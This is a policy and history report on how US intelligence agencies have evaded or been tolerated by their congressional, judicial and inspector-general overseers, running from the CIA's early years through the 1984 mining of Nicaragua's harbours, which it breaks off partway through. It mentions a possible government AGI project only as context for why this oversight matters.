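# US intelligence agencies and their overseers: evasion, acquiescence and the risk in a government AGI project

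## Who oversees US intelligence and how oversight can fail

Intelligence oversight in the United States means checking secret agencies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), on behalf of a public that cannot see what they do. Congress has two committees for this, a special court in Washington reviews requests for surveillance, and officials called inspectors general investigate from inside the agencies. Most of this system dates from the late 1970s, after congressional inquiries in 1975 and 1976 exposed a series of abuses.

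Agencies have nonetheless spent years running programmes that caused an outcry once the public heard of them. One view is that the agencies hid these programmes from their overseers. Another is that committee leaders and judges knew about many of them and let them continue. The right reform depends on which is true. More briefings and harsher penalties for concealment make sense if agencies are hiding programmes. They do little if overseers go along with what they hear, and more briefings may even make things worse, since officials can later point to them as a kind of consent.

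Some writers expect or want the government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, in a single project under the intelligence or security services. Such a project would be secret from the start, and the same committees, judges and inspectors would be nearly the only outsiders able to check it.

### What the committees must learn

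The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates from 1976 and its House counterpart, the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, from 1977. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, part of the amended National Security Act of 1947, require the president to ensure that both committees are kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun, and to report illegal activities promptly. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* (2006), by Alfred Cumming of the Congressional Research Service, traces the key phrase to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. When Congress added the phrase to intelligence law in 1980, the Senate committee said it expected agencies to volunteer information as well as answer requests.

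The 1980 act put this duty on the CIA's director and the heads of the other agencies. In 1991 Congress extended it to the president. The Senate committee reasoned that a president, who commands every agency, may know things that no single agency head does.

Agencies must inform the congressional intelligence committees of their activities, but Congress stated outright that they do not need the committees' approval before starting one. The committees instead rely on money and persuasion. An agency may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funding, and each committee must alert its chamber to any intelligence matter that needs the chamber's attention.

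Officials also have some room to withhold information. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires them to inform the committees only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Yet Congress also barred anyone from withholding information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. Cumming reads the legislative history as showing that Congress accepted the withholding of a programme's sensitive details in "extremely rare circumstances", but never recognised a right to conceal that the programme exists.

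A more routine gap may matter as much. Outside covert action, each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Notice should generally follow within 14 days of the agency deciding that an activity is reportable, so the deadline never applies if the agency doesn't make that decision.

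### Covert action, collection and the Gang of Eight

Much of the oversight an activity receives depends on whether it counts as covert action or as intelligence collection. A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role, such as secretly paying a foreign newspaper to attack a minister. Tapping the minister's telephone is collection, because the legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence.

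The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires a "finding" for covert action, a written decision by the president that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and put the decision in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve past actions or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. It must name every agency that will take a significant part, and no agency may spend money on a covert action without one. The Congressional Research Service noted in its 2018 paper on definitions that clandestine activities such as intelligence collection do not need a finding.

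An activity's label can also determine which committee hears of it. Military operations fall under separate rules and are reported to the defence committees. The Congressional Research Service recorded an old concern in Congress that the Pentagon had applied one military category, "operational preparation of the environment", so broadly that some operations escaped oversight by the intelligence committees.

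Ordinarily the president must report a finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", the president may tell only the Gang of Eight: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The statute does not define "extraordinary", so the president decides what qualifies, though the negotiators who settled the 1991 text wrote that they had in mind actions so sensitive, or so risky to life, that as few people as possible should know.

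A president may also give Congress no advance notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why they weren't told beforehand. The 1991 negotiators took "timely" to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote to them that he expected to give notice within a few days, but would rely on his constitutional powers to justify any longer delay. Neither side gave up its position, and the wording still allows both readings.

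Congress tightened the exception in 2010. When a president restricts a finding to the Gang of Eight, the other committee members must now receive a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either give them all access to the finding or submit a new statement of reasons for restricting it, and the law doesn't limit how many times a president can extend the restriction this way. The White House must also record which members learned of the finding and when.

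In 1980 President Jimmy Carter mounted operations to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees in advance, which the law of the time arguably allowed. Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, was furious. According to Cumming's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2010), Bayh proposed that future presidents tell a small group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". A senior Republican on the committee sided with Carter. Later that year Congress wrote such a group, the Gang of Eight, into law. The 1980 act also cut the number of committees told about covert action from as many as eight to two, in exchange for notice that would normally come before the operation.

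Bayh's experience complicates both views of the history. Although he chaired the committee, he did not know about Iran, yet he had already agreed to keep from his own committee certain operations that the president had disclosed to him alone. "I suggested to Goldwater we keep it to ourselves," he recalled, and Barry Goldwater, the committee's vice chairman, agreed.

### The Gang of Four and the rules of the room

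For sensitive collection programmes, the agencies often brief a still smaller group, the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. This "Gang of Four" has no basis in statute or in either committee's rules. The practice is older than the committees themselves, and it survives because the agencies prefer it and successive committee leaders have accepted it. The briefings are generally oral, and the committees' staff directors sometimes attend. Some critics call the practice unlawful. Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, whom President Barack Obama chose in 2009 to lead the intelligence community and the CIA, defended it for cases where exposure could lead to deaths. In their view, the law let them choose how to inform the committees of such matters but still required them to do so.

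The Gang of Eight's conditions are stricter. Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members could not take notes, seek advice from their counsel or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Panetta likewise said in 2009 that people who can tell no one what they have learned cannot consult their staffs or better-informed members, and so cannot really oversee the agencies. Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee from 2007, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings because the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

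Cumming found no statute that forbids a committee's leaders to share a restricted briefing with the rest of the committee. The executive branch seems to have imposed the limits on sharing, and members have generally complied. The committees' own rules, as they stood in 2006, entitled every member to see all papers the committee received, but an oral briefing leaves no papers. By January 2010 neither committee appeared to have written procedures for handling restricted notices, although Congress had told them to set procedures for such reporting in general. In its bill for fiscal year 2010, the House committee tried to replace the Gang of Eight provision with rules that the committees would write themselves. The White House answered that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto.

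Defenders of restricted notice argue that it protects ongoing operations, and that members who object can still take their concerns to the president or use the appropriations process to stop the money. The appropriations remedy is hard to use because a member needs a majority to cut off funds, and most of that majority would be colleagues who do not know the programme exists and whom she believes she is not allowed to tell. That leaves private protest to the president, who has usually approved the programme already.

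Since 2022 Congress has required the head of an intelligence agency to give notice before creating a "controlled access programme", a compartment open only to people whom officials have formally granted access. The notice must go to the party leaders and the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the whole intelligence community, must also brief these leaders and committees on each programme at least twice a year. The rules inform more members of Congress than before, but only the leaders and the four committees.

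### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, has a narrower job than the committees. It rules on government requests for surveillance, mainly inside the United States or aimed at Americans, and has no authority over covert action. The Chief Justice picks its judges from sitting federal district judges. The original court had seven, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*; today there are 11, who serve part-time for at most seven years. The president nominated and the Senate confirmed each of them as a district judge, but no one confirms them for this post.

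The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court describes its weekly routine on its website. One judge is on duty at a time. The government submits a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling, without knowing which judge will get it. A staff lawyer, or "legal advisor", studies the draft, often questions the government about it, and writes the judge an analysis that points out weaknesses. The judge may then approve the request, ask for more facts, hold a hearing, attach conditions or refuse. Because this review happens at the draft stage, the government can amend or withdraw a request that the judge is likely to refuse.

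The proceedings are secret and usually one-sided. At a hearing the judge sees, at a minimum, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. Nobody appears for the target, though the court can appoint outside advocates in some cases. A company that receives an order may contest it. The court points out that ordinary judges also approve criminal wiretaps behind closed doors with only the government present. But a criminal wiretap often leads to a trial, where defence lawyers can challenge it, and intelligence surveillance seldom does.

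The judge's review depends on the kind of request. To wiretap a particular person under the original 1978 scheme, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from inside the United States without individual warrants. Under it, the judge reviews the government's general certifications and its rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but does not rule on each target. In both cases the government supplies the facts, so the judge can be only as well informed as the agency's account allows.

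### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within but runs none of its programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general established by law, including one for the CIA and one for the intelligence community. The president nominates these two, the Senate confirms them, and they report to both the head of the agency and Congress. If they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they must immediately report it to the agency head, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress unaltered. Intelligence employees may also bring them an "urgent concern" meant for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 settled that inspectors general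 decide which concerns qualify as urgent.

The inspectors general can make recommendations, but they cannot order anyone to stop. Under a U.S. Code (2021) provision, the Director of National Intelligence may block an inquiry by the community-wide inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must report the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The president can remove either inspector general after giving the same committees advance notice. Inspectors general therefore almost always depend on the intelligence committees to act, which helps a great deal when an agency has been hiding something from the committees but not much when they already know.

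### Evasion, acquiescence and capture

In this report, an overseer is a person or body outside an agency with a legal duty to check it. Inspectors general work inside the agency but also count as overseers because they answer to Congress as well as to the agency head. Overseers can fail in several ways.

Evasion occurs when an agency or the White House keeps an overseer from learning what it needs to know, through silence, delay or false statements. Acquiescence occurs when an overseer knows enough to object or act but lets the programme continue. Some acquiescence is proper, since an overseer that studies a programme and finds it lawful and wise should let it continue. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the agency it checks. It is a lasting condition, so a single episode cannot establish it.

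These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. When a newspaper reveals a programme, the public learns that the overseers had not objected openly, which would be true whether they knew nothing, knew and approved, or had long since stopped asking hard questions. The participants' own accounts do not settle the matter, because a senator who went along has a motive to say that nobody told her, and an official who left things out has a motive to say that he briefed everyone.

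In July 2009, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee could not agree even on whether it had been properly notified of a secret counterterrorism programme, though both had access to the committee's files. According to press reports that Cumming collected, Panetta, by then running the CIA, told lawmakers that former Vice President Dick Cheney had ordered the agency to keep the programme from the intelligence committees. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, said "We were kept in the dark." Christopher Bond, her vice chairman, replied that the committee's own records showed proper notice, but she rejected this.

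The Cheney allegation also raises a possibility besides agencies evading overseers on their own initiative and overseers acquiescing. The agency may simply have obeyed a president, or someone speaking for the president, who chose to bypass the overseers. This is still evasion, but by the White House, and the usual remedies, such as threatening CIA officers with prosecution for concealment, do little to prevent it. The 1991 act at least put the duty to inform the committees on the president, though it is hard to see who would enforce it against a president the committees did not want to confront.

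### Five questions

Five questions help to tell these failures apart: whom officials told, when they told them, how accurate the account was, what the people who heard it could do in response, and what they did.

Suppose an agency starts copying the passenger lists of every international ferry that leaves an American port. Three years later a newspaper finds out, and the chairwoman of the Senate committee turns out never to have objected in public. Here are two histories that fit those facts.

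| Question | Evasion | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | The chairwoman | The chairwoman and vice chairman |
| When? | In the third year | Before the copying began |
| How accurately? | They claimed to copy only suspects' names | They described the full scale |
| What could she do? | Very little, as she had no reason to worry | Question officials, protest to the president, press for a full committee briefing, seek to cut the funds |
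| What did she do? | Thanked the briefer | Voted for the money in two successive years |

If the president's lawyer had ordered the agency to mislead her, none of the five answers in the evasion column would change. To catch this version, we would have to ask not only whom officials told, but also who chose that audience and who decided what it would hear.

A harder case falls between the table's columns. Officials give the chairwoman an accurate account, but orally, a month after the copying began, with no notes and no lawyer in the room. She writes to the president to object and gets no reply. Then she votes for the annual intelligence bill, in which the ferry programme is one secret line among hundreds. By the definition she acquiesced, since she knew enough to act and the programme went on. But she did object, and her options were weaker than they look in the table, partly because of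 restrictions that her predecessors had accepted although no statute seems to impose them. How to judge her depends mostly on what she could have done, and two fair-minded people could disagree about that.

None of these histories would prove that the agencies had captured their overseers. For that, one would want to see the same final outcome in programme after programme, under different chairs and presidents, including when the overseers had full information and an easy way to object.

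## Congress and the CIA before 1976

Congress created the CIA in 1947, but for almost thirty years no committee's main job was to oversee it. Oversight fell to each chamber's armed services and appropriations committees, which were already responsible for the armed forces. Neither chamber voted on this arrangement. The Senate Armed Services Committee claimed the CIA because it had handled the law that created the agency. The House Armed Services Committee got it when another committee did not press a claim, and the appropriations committees were involved because they had to fund it.

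In each committee the chairman chose a few colleagues he trusted and formed an informal subcommittee on the CIA. Britt Snider's *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a history published by the CIA, describes how these groups worked. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee had five members in 1951, when it met once, and three in 1953. Members heard of meetings by word of mouth. Usually nobody made a transcript, and often the only record was a memo by a CIA official in the room. If senators took notes, the agency kept them, because the subcommittees had no safe place for secret papers. The director of central intelligence, who ran the CIA, saved the most sensitive matters for private talks with the chairmen, sometimes over breakfast or at their homes.

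These chairmen were among the most powerful people in Congress. Richard Russell of Georgia ran Senate Armed Services for most of the years from 1951 to 1969 and sat on the Appropriations Committee throughout. He and his peers thought that the CIA was fighting a secret war against communism and that a talkative Congress would get in its way. They wanted no surprises from the director, so that if an operation came to light they could say they had known. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the agency's relations with Congress, recalled that the agency had no wish to hide things from them but "couldn't get them to sit still and listen."

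### The hidden budget

Congress voted money for the CIA every year within the much larger defence budget, where few members could find it. In a review of *The CIA and Congress*, by the political scientist David Barrett, Snider (2006) reports Barrett's finding that this funding rose from $40 million for fiscal year 1948 to $587 million by 1953. Only the men who controlled the defence budget could have pushed through such large increases for a new and unproven agency.

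Congress gave the CIA's spending little attention. The Senate appropriations subcommittee held no meeting on the CIA in 1957. In 1958 the Senate held one budget hearing, off the record, at which the director, Allen Dulles, surveyed world affairs. According to the CIA's notes, the senators asked nothing about operations, tactics or finances. The House Appropriations Committee wanted more detail and hired more staff to get it. Yet when Dulles pressed the House subcommittees for more hearings, one exasperated staff member asked why the agency wanted them, since it always got the money it asked for.

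The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine only the CIA's routine spending, such as conference travel. In 1959 it told the House Armed Services Committee that it would stop even this, because the CIA refused it meaningful access. The committee urged the two sides to settle their differences, but a trial arrangement failed, and in 1962 the committee let the GAO end its audits. The committee knew that the CIA was withholding information and accepted it.

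### Saltonstall, Mansfield and the vote of 1956

Mike Mansfield, a Democratic senator from Montana, proposed in 1953 and again in 1954 that a single joint committee of Congress, with its own professional staff, oversee the CIA. Neither attempt succeeded. By January 1956 about 35 senators had joined him as sponsors, and the Senate Rules Committee then backed the plan by seven votes to two.

The CIA worked against the Mansfield resolution. Dulles maintained that the matter was for Congress to decide, but in a memo of November 1955 he told President Dwight Eisenhower that he "would prefer the 'status quo'", according to CIA's *Mansfield Resolution*, a set of research notes for an internal history. In March 1956 the agency's legislative counsel, Norman Paul (1956), in a memo also titled *Mansfield Resolution*, listed the Republican sponsors by how loyally they supported the president's programme.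 He suggested that Dulles speak personally with Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services. Eisenhower set up a White House board of consultants on intelligence, partly to persuade senators that they need not act.

On the Senate floor that April, Mansfield asked Saltonstall how often the CIA briefed its overseers. Saltonstall said it did so at least twice a year in the Armed Services Committee and once in the Appropriations Committee. He added that agency officials never refused to answer questions. "It is a question of our reluctance, if you will, to seek information" on subjects that he, as a member of Congress and a citizen, "would rather not have", he said. Mansfield replied that this answer told the whole story.

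Saltonstall's position had some merit. He made an exception for information essential to his duties, and senators can't reveal secrets they don't know. But a senator who doesn't ask questions leaves the CIA director to judge what is essential.

Russell insisted that the subcommittee did ask questions, and said Dulles had answered all of them, including some about activities "which it almost chills the marrow of a man to hear about". Henry Dworshak, who sat on an appropriations subcommittee responsible for the CIA, complained that Dulles had refused to give him figures on spending and staff. Both men may have been telling the truth, since Dulles depended on Russell and so had much more reason to answer him than to answer Dworshak.

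The Senate defeated Mansfield's resolution by 59 votes to 27. At least a dozen of its sponsors deserted him, and no member of the two CIA subcommittees voted for it. The agency's research notes attribute the result to White House pressure and senators' fear of offending Russell. Afterwards both Senate committees made their CIA subcommittees official, but with nearly the same few men on each, and the two soon began to meet together.

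### How much did the early overseers know?

A paper in the CIA's files describes oversight in these years as "informal and nominal", which is the usual view. Barrett spent ten years in archives and drew on legislators' private papers and Pforzheimer's work diaries. He concluded that members of Congress knew more, and asked for more, than historians had thought.

The number of briefings is his most surprising evidence but perhaps the weakest. In 1958 Dulles appeared 27 times before 16 committees. Most of this testimony concerned the 1957 Soviet satellite launch and Soviet military strength, and several committees also wanted to know why the CIA had failed to foresee a coup in Iraq. Legislators were holding the agency to account for its forecasts, which matters, but they learned little about what it was doing abroad. The budget hearing at which no senator asked about operations took place the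 same year.

Barrett has stronger evidence that the overseers knew about the CIA's spending than that they knew about particular operations. He shows that by the early 1950s they knew that almost two-thirds of the agency's resources went to covert action, and that they kept raising its budget. But he found no record that the CIA briefed Congress in advance on any covert action before 1961, and no record of any briefing on the 1953 operation that restored the Shah of Iran. He supposes that the subcommittee leaders heard about the agency's part in the 1954 overthrow of Guatemala's government, since the press was already speculating about it. Missing records prove little when chairmen and directors talked alone and wrote nothing down, so whether the briefings took place remains an open question.

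Disclosure to Congress could be casual, as it was with the U-2 spy plane. Dulles first mentioned the programme to a member of Congress in December 1955, about a year after it began, when he stopped at Saltonstall's house for cocktails. He then told the subcommittee leaders and left them to inform others as they saw fit. In 1960, after the Soviet Union shot one of the planes down, Dulles was mortified to learn that nobody had told the Speaker of the House. Even then he did not tell the committees that Eisenhower had personally approved the flights.

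The Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles in April 1961, is the case that best supports Barrett's argument. That January Dulles told the House appropriations subcommittee about the propaganda campaign, the bases and the number of Cubans in training. In March he described the invasion plans in more detail to the House Armed Services subcommittee, whose members "seemed satisfied with what they had heard", according to an internal CIA memo. President John Kennedy separately told William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, about the plans. Of the members of Congress who knew beforehand, only Fulbright is on record as objecting.

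Barrett's revision therefore holds for budgets, forecasts and at least one major operation, but remains unproven for most other major operations. If the overseers knew more than historians had assumed, they also had less excuse for asking so little, so the revision does not much improve their reputation.

Many surviving accounts of the meetings come from CIA officials, and the agency had an interest in recording that it offered more than members of Congress wanted to hear. Snider had been the agency's inspector general, though he had also been general counsel of the Senate intelligence committee. Saltonstall's remark is valuable because he made it in open debate, against his own interest.

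### Laos, Chile and the Hughes–Ryan amendment

By 1971 Russell was dead and the Vietnam War had made younger members suspicious of the executive branch. That year Senator Stuart Symington acknowledged that the CIA had been running a secret war in Laos for years. John Stennis, Russell's successor at Armed Services, blocked the bills that followed, and his CIA subcommittee held no meetings all year. In private he warned Richard Helms, the CIA's director, that Congress might curtail the agency's work around the world unless it got out of Laos. Helms then asked the White House for permission to end the programme, so Stennis could evidently influence the agency in private when he chose to.

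In 1973 William Colby, about to become director, had a file of nearly 700 pages on the agency's possible past misconduct, known inside the CIA as the "family jewels". It covered mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting people and dealings with organised crime over plans to kill Fidel Castro. Colby raised it privately with Stennis and Symington, and with Edward Hébert and Lucien Nedzi of House Armed Services, and assured them that the activities had ended. Only Nedzi asked to read the file, and he took no further action.

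In April 1974 Colby testified in secret to Nedzi's subcommittee about Chile, where the armed forces had overthrown President Salvador Allende the year before. He described propaganda that the CIA had used against Allende's candidacy in 1970, and denied that it had any part in the 1973 coup. He told only Nedzi that in 1970 President Richard Nixon had also ordered the agency to try to keep Allende from taking office, and that it had explored a coup with Chilean officers. Michael Harrington, a Democratic congressman who had pressed for an inquiry, read the transcript and, by Snider's account, leaked its substance.

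The outcry produced the Hughes–Ryan amendment, which President Gerald Ford signed on 30 December 1974. It required the president to approve each covert action personally, in a finding, and to have the finding reported to six committees, covering armed services, foreign affairs and appropriations in each chamber. The law gave the foreign affairs committees a part in overseeing the CIA for the first time, and made it harder for presidents to deny knowing about covert actions.

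### The Church and Pike inquiries

Eight days before Ford signed the amendment, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement at home. Both chambers set up special committees to investigate. The Senate committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho, included none of the men who had led the old CIA subcommittees. The House first chose Nedzi to lead its committee. His fellow Democrats turned on him in June 1975, when the *Times* revealed that he had heard about the family jewels two years earlier, and Otis Pike of New York replaced him in July.

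Church's inquiry concentrated on abuses. At its first public hearing he called the CIA a "rogue elephant rampaging out of control". The Church Committee worked for 15 months, interviewed more than 800 people and obtained agency documents and access to staff on terms it negotiated with Colby. It exposed, among other things, FBI and CIA campaigns against domestic dissenters and the NSA's interception of telegrams. In April 1976 the committee rejected its chairman's description of the CIA. In Snider's summary, it found that the agency had sometimes broken the law and violated Americans' rights, but had on the whole followed the executive branch's direction. It also found that the agency's overseers in Congress had known very little, which allowed many of the abuses, and it urged the Senate to create a permanent intelligence committee.

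Pike instead asked what intelligence cost, how well it worked and who controlled it. His committee had about five months. It used the CIA's own post-mortems on its failed forecasts, budget testimony that Colby gave behind closed doors, and a survey of ten years of covert action, with close study of operations in Italy, Iraq and Angola. It also subpoenaed records of the 40 Committee, a group of senior officials who considered covert actions for the president. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines 1998) quotes the committee's conclusion that the agency, "far from being out of control", had been "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser. The committee had found cases in which the White House forced an operation on a reluctant CIA. Pike had at first privately agreed with Church that the agency was a rogue elephant, but he ended with a higher regard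 for it.

The Church and Pike committees looked at different evidence and both found that the CIA was responsive to the president, which makes the finding hard to dismiss. But the agency did not just wait for instructions. *The Dulles Era, 1953-1961*, a Church Committee staff history, says it "assumed the initiative" in working out how covert operations could serve American policy. The finding also covers only the president's control of the CIA, not what Congress knew. Pike's committee was more critical on that subject, concluding that foreign intelligence cost three or four times as much as Congress had been told.

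### Why the House suppressed the Pike report

Pike's committee voted on 23 January 1976 to release its report. Haines gives the vote as nine to seven, but the committee had only 13 members, so the count of nine to four in The New York Review of Books must be right. Six days later the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the president certified that it contained nothing harmful to the CIA's work. Democrats cast 127 of the 246 votes to withhold it.

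The argument over publication began in September 1975, when Pike's committee published part of a CIA summary from the eve of the 1973 Middle East war. The White House said four of the published words revealed an ability to monitor Egyptian communications, and Ford cut off the committee's access to secret documents. To restore it, Pike agreed that the president would settle future disputes over releasing classified material. In a letter to Pike on 15 January 1976, Ford cited "our agreement" and refused to let the committee publish its covert-action documents (The White House, 1976). Pike later maintained that the agreement did not cover the final report, but his opponents thought the committee was breaking its word.

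Two events helped the opponents of release. Gunmen had killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December, and the White House and retired intelligence officers used his death to argue that exposure endangered lives, as Rick Perlstein recounts in The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*. Then large parts of the draft reached the *Times* and CBS News just before the House voted. Most members had not read the report. Wayne Hays, an Ohio Democrat, said he would probably vote against release because he didn't know what was in it. After the House voted against release, Pike said it had "just voted not to release a document it had not read."

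The *Village Voice* printed a leaked copy in February, but the dispute over the leak overshadowed Pike's recommendations. The House did not create a permanent intelligence committee until July 1977, more than a year after the Senate. The House vote on releasing the report looks much like the 1956 vote because a majority again preferred to leave intelligence secrets with the president, this time against the advice of its own investigators.

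### The five questions

Four episodes have enough detail to test.

| Question | U-2 programme | Bay of Pigs | Chile coup plans, 1970 | Family jewels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | Saltonstall, then the subcommittee leaders | Two House subcommittees, Senate Armed Services leaders and Fulbright | Nedzi | Two senators and two House members |
| When? | A year after it began | Up to three months before | Four years later | After the activities had ended, by Colby's account |
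| How accurately? | Unclear at first; in 1960 Dulles left out Eisenhower's approval | In some detail | More fully than Colby told the subcommittee | Nedzi saw the file; the others relied on Colby |
| What could they do? | Question the president, cut funds | The same | Tell colleagues, investigate | Investigate; the senators could delay Colby's confirmation |
| What did they do? | Told few colleagues | Nothing on record, apart from Fulbright's objection | Nothing that Snider records | Nothing further |

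The last two columns support the evasion reading for the period before disclosure. Overseers cannot stop a coup plan that they learn of four years later, or a mail-opening programme that has already closed. In Chile, Nixon gave the order, so he was at least as responsible as the agency. Eisenhower had also tried to limit what Congress heard, telling Dulles in 1958 that he testified far too often. Acquiescence fits the Bay of Pigs and the events of 1973, when four legislators learned of serious abuses and did not tell the public or start an inquiry.

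Saltonstall's reluctance is harder to classify, but it is closer to acquiescence than to evasion. Acquiescence requires an overseer to know enough to act, and he often chose not to know. Still, nobody was keeping the information from him, and he knew enough to ask for it. The excuse that overseers lacked power hardly applies to him, because he and Russell had more control over the agency's money than any later intelligence committee leader.

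The evidence that the CIA captured its overseers is mixed. The same small group ran oversight for two decades, under presidents of both parties, and helped the agency keep other committees out. Harrington called Nedzi "co-opted". But Nedzi's subcommittee had carried out the most thorough congressional investigation of the CIA up to that time, into its part in the Watergate affair, and Stennis had pushed Helms towards leaving Laos. Russell's generation had also come to the job already convinced that the CIA needed secrecy and a free hand, so the agency did not have to win them over. Probably only a change of chairman could have produced a different kind of oversight.

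## The mining of Nicaragua's harbours, 1984

The 1980 act gave the intelligence committees a right to advance notice of "any significant anticipated intelligence activity". Early in 1984 the CIA mined the harbours of Nicaragua, a country with which the United States was not at war. The House committee heard about it within weeks, but the Senate committee heard only a single sentence, about two months late. The Senate committee and the CIA's director, William Casey, then disagreed over whether that sentence counted as informing the committee.

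### The programme the senators had approved

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in 1979. In December 1981 President Ronald Reagan signed a finding that authorised the CIA to train exiles, known as the Contras, to fight them. The administration maintained that it wanted only to stop Nicaragua from arming guerrillas in El Salvador, but many Contras plainly wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas. Edward Boland, chairman of the House intelligence committee, proposed an amendment that barred the CIA from spending money for that purpose. Congress passed the Boland Amendment in December 1982.

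The two committees then took different positions. In July 1983 the House voted by 228 to 195 to end support for the fighting, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Activities of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (1985). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had a Republican majority and was more willing to accept the programme, but thought it had outgrown what members had first understood. The committee refused to approve more money until the president set out his aims in a new finding, according to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1985). Casey brought a draft in August 1983, senators told him it was too broad, and the administration revised it.

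Reagan signed the new finding in September. Snider writes that under it, CIA personnel would take no part in paramilitary activities and would channel help through citizens of other countries. The Senate committee approved funds almost unanimously. A compromise with the House capped the year's spending at $24 million and barred the use of the CIA's reserve fund, so the administration would have to come back to Congress if the money ran out.

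Until then the oversight system had worked much as its designers intended. Senators had asked hard questions and got a narrower policy. They also came away believing that Americans in the programme only paid and trained others to fight, and most still believed this the following March.

### Mines from an American ship

The administration doubted Congress would keep paying for the war, and early in 1984 it directed the CIA to intensify its operations. The mining was part of this. The CIA leased a ship, with Americans aboard, that transferred mines to speedboats operated by Latin Americans from outside Nicaragua who worked for the agency. The mines damaged more than half a dozen ships from five countries, according to *U.S. 'right' to mine ports* (1984), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Some officials said the mines carried small charges, meant to harass the Sandinistas, not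 sink ships.

Reagan approved the mining in writing. Barry Goldwater, by then the Senate committee's chairman, dated the approval to February in a letter he wrote to Casey soon after learning of it (Goldwater 1984, *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter*). But press accounts put the first mines in early January. Either there was an earlier approval, or Goldwater had the month wrong, or the CIA began before the president signed.

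The men who drove the boats were citizens of other countries, so the agency could have argued that the September finding covered the operation. But they answered to the CIA, not the Contras, and Americans were on the ship. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, said the harbours had been mined "with American mines from an American ship under American command".

### What each committee heard, and when

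On 12 January Casey wrote to Goldwater and Moynihan that the CIA wanted to draw the full $24 million. This surprised Robert Simmons, the committee's staff director. He told Clair George, the CIA's liaison officer, that members would probably want to see Casey before their February recess. *It Sought Delays in Senate Briefing* (Gwertzman, 1984), a *New York Times* report, gives Simmons's account of what followed.

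The liaison officer asked the committee to wait until after the recess. He said the administration was still deciding whether to seek more money and that Secretary of State George Shultz should be the lead witness. Goldwater agreed to 29 February. On 24 February the CIA asked for another delay because Shultz would be unavailable, and Simmons refused. Three days later Casey himself telephoned Goldwater, who gave him until 8 March.

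The CIA had meanwhile briefed the House committee on 31 January, without the senators' knowledge. It is less certain what the agency disclosed there. Goldwater wrote that his House counterpart knew about the mining. In The Post's *White House* (1984), a New York tabloid report, senior officials accused Democrats on the House committee of leaking secret details of a briefing by Casey on the mine-laying, which suggests that he had given them some. Even if he told the committee about the mining on 31 January, the operation was probably some weeks old by then.

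On 1 March the rebels announced that there were mines in the port of Corinto. Nicaragua's foreign minister blamed the CIA in a note to Shultz the next day, and his government circulated the note at the UN in the Security Council's *Letter dated 7 March 1984 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua* (1984). Both the mining and the accusation against the CIA were therefore public when Casey finally appeared before the committee on 8 March. He spent one sentence on the mining in a meeting of about two hours. By Simmons's account, he mentioned mines in three harbours while listing what the rebels had accomplished, and phrased it so that they seemed to have acted alone. He said much the same on 13 March, and the committee backed the administration's request for another $21 million.

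The first real question came from outside the intelligence committee. Claiborne Pell, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, was troubled by reports of damaged ships and asked the committee for information. Gary Schmitt, the intelligence committee's minority staff director, passed the request to the CIA, which replied on 30 March and mentioned "unilaterally controlled Latino assets". Simmons, who had worked for the CIA for ten years, knew this meant that the United States was in charge of the men laying the mines. Schmitt asked for a full briefing, and on 2 April the staff learned about the ship.

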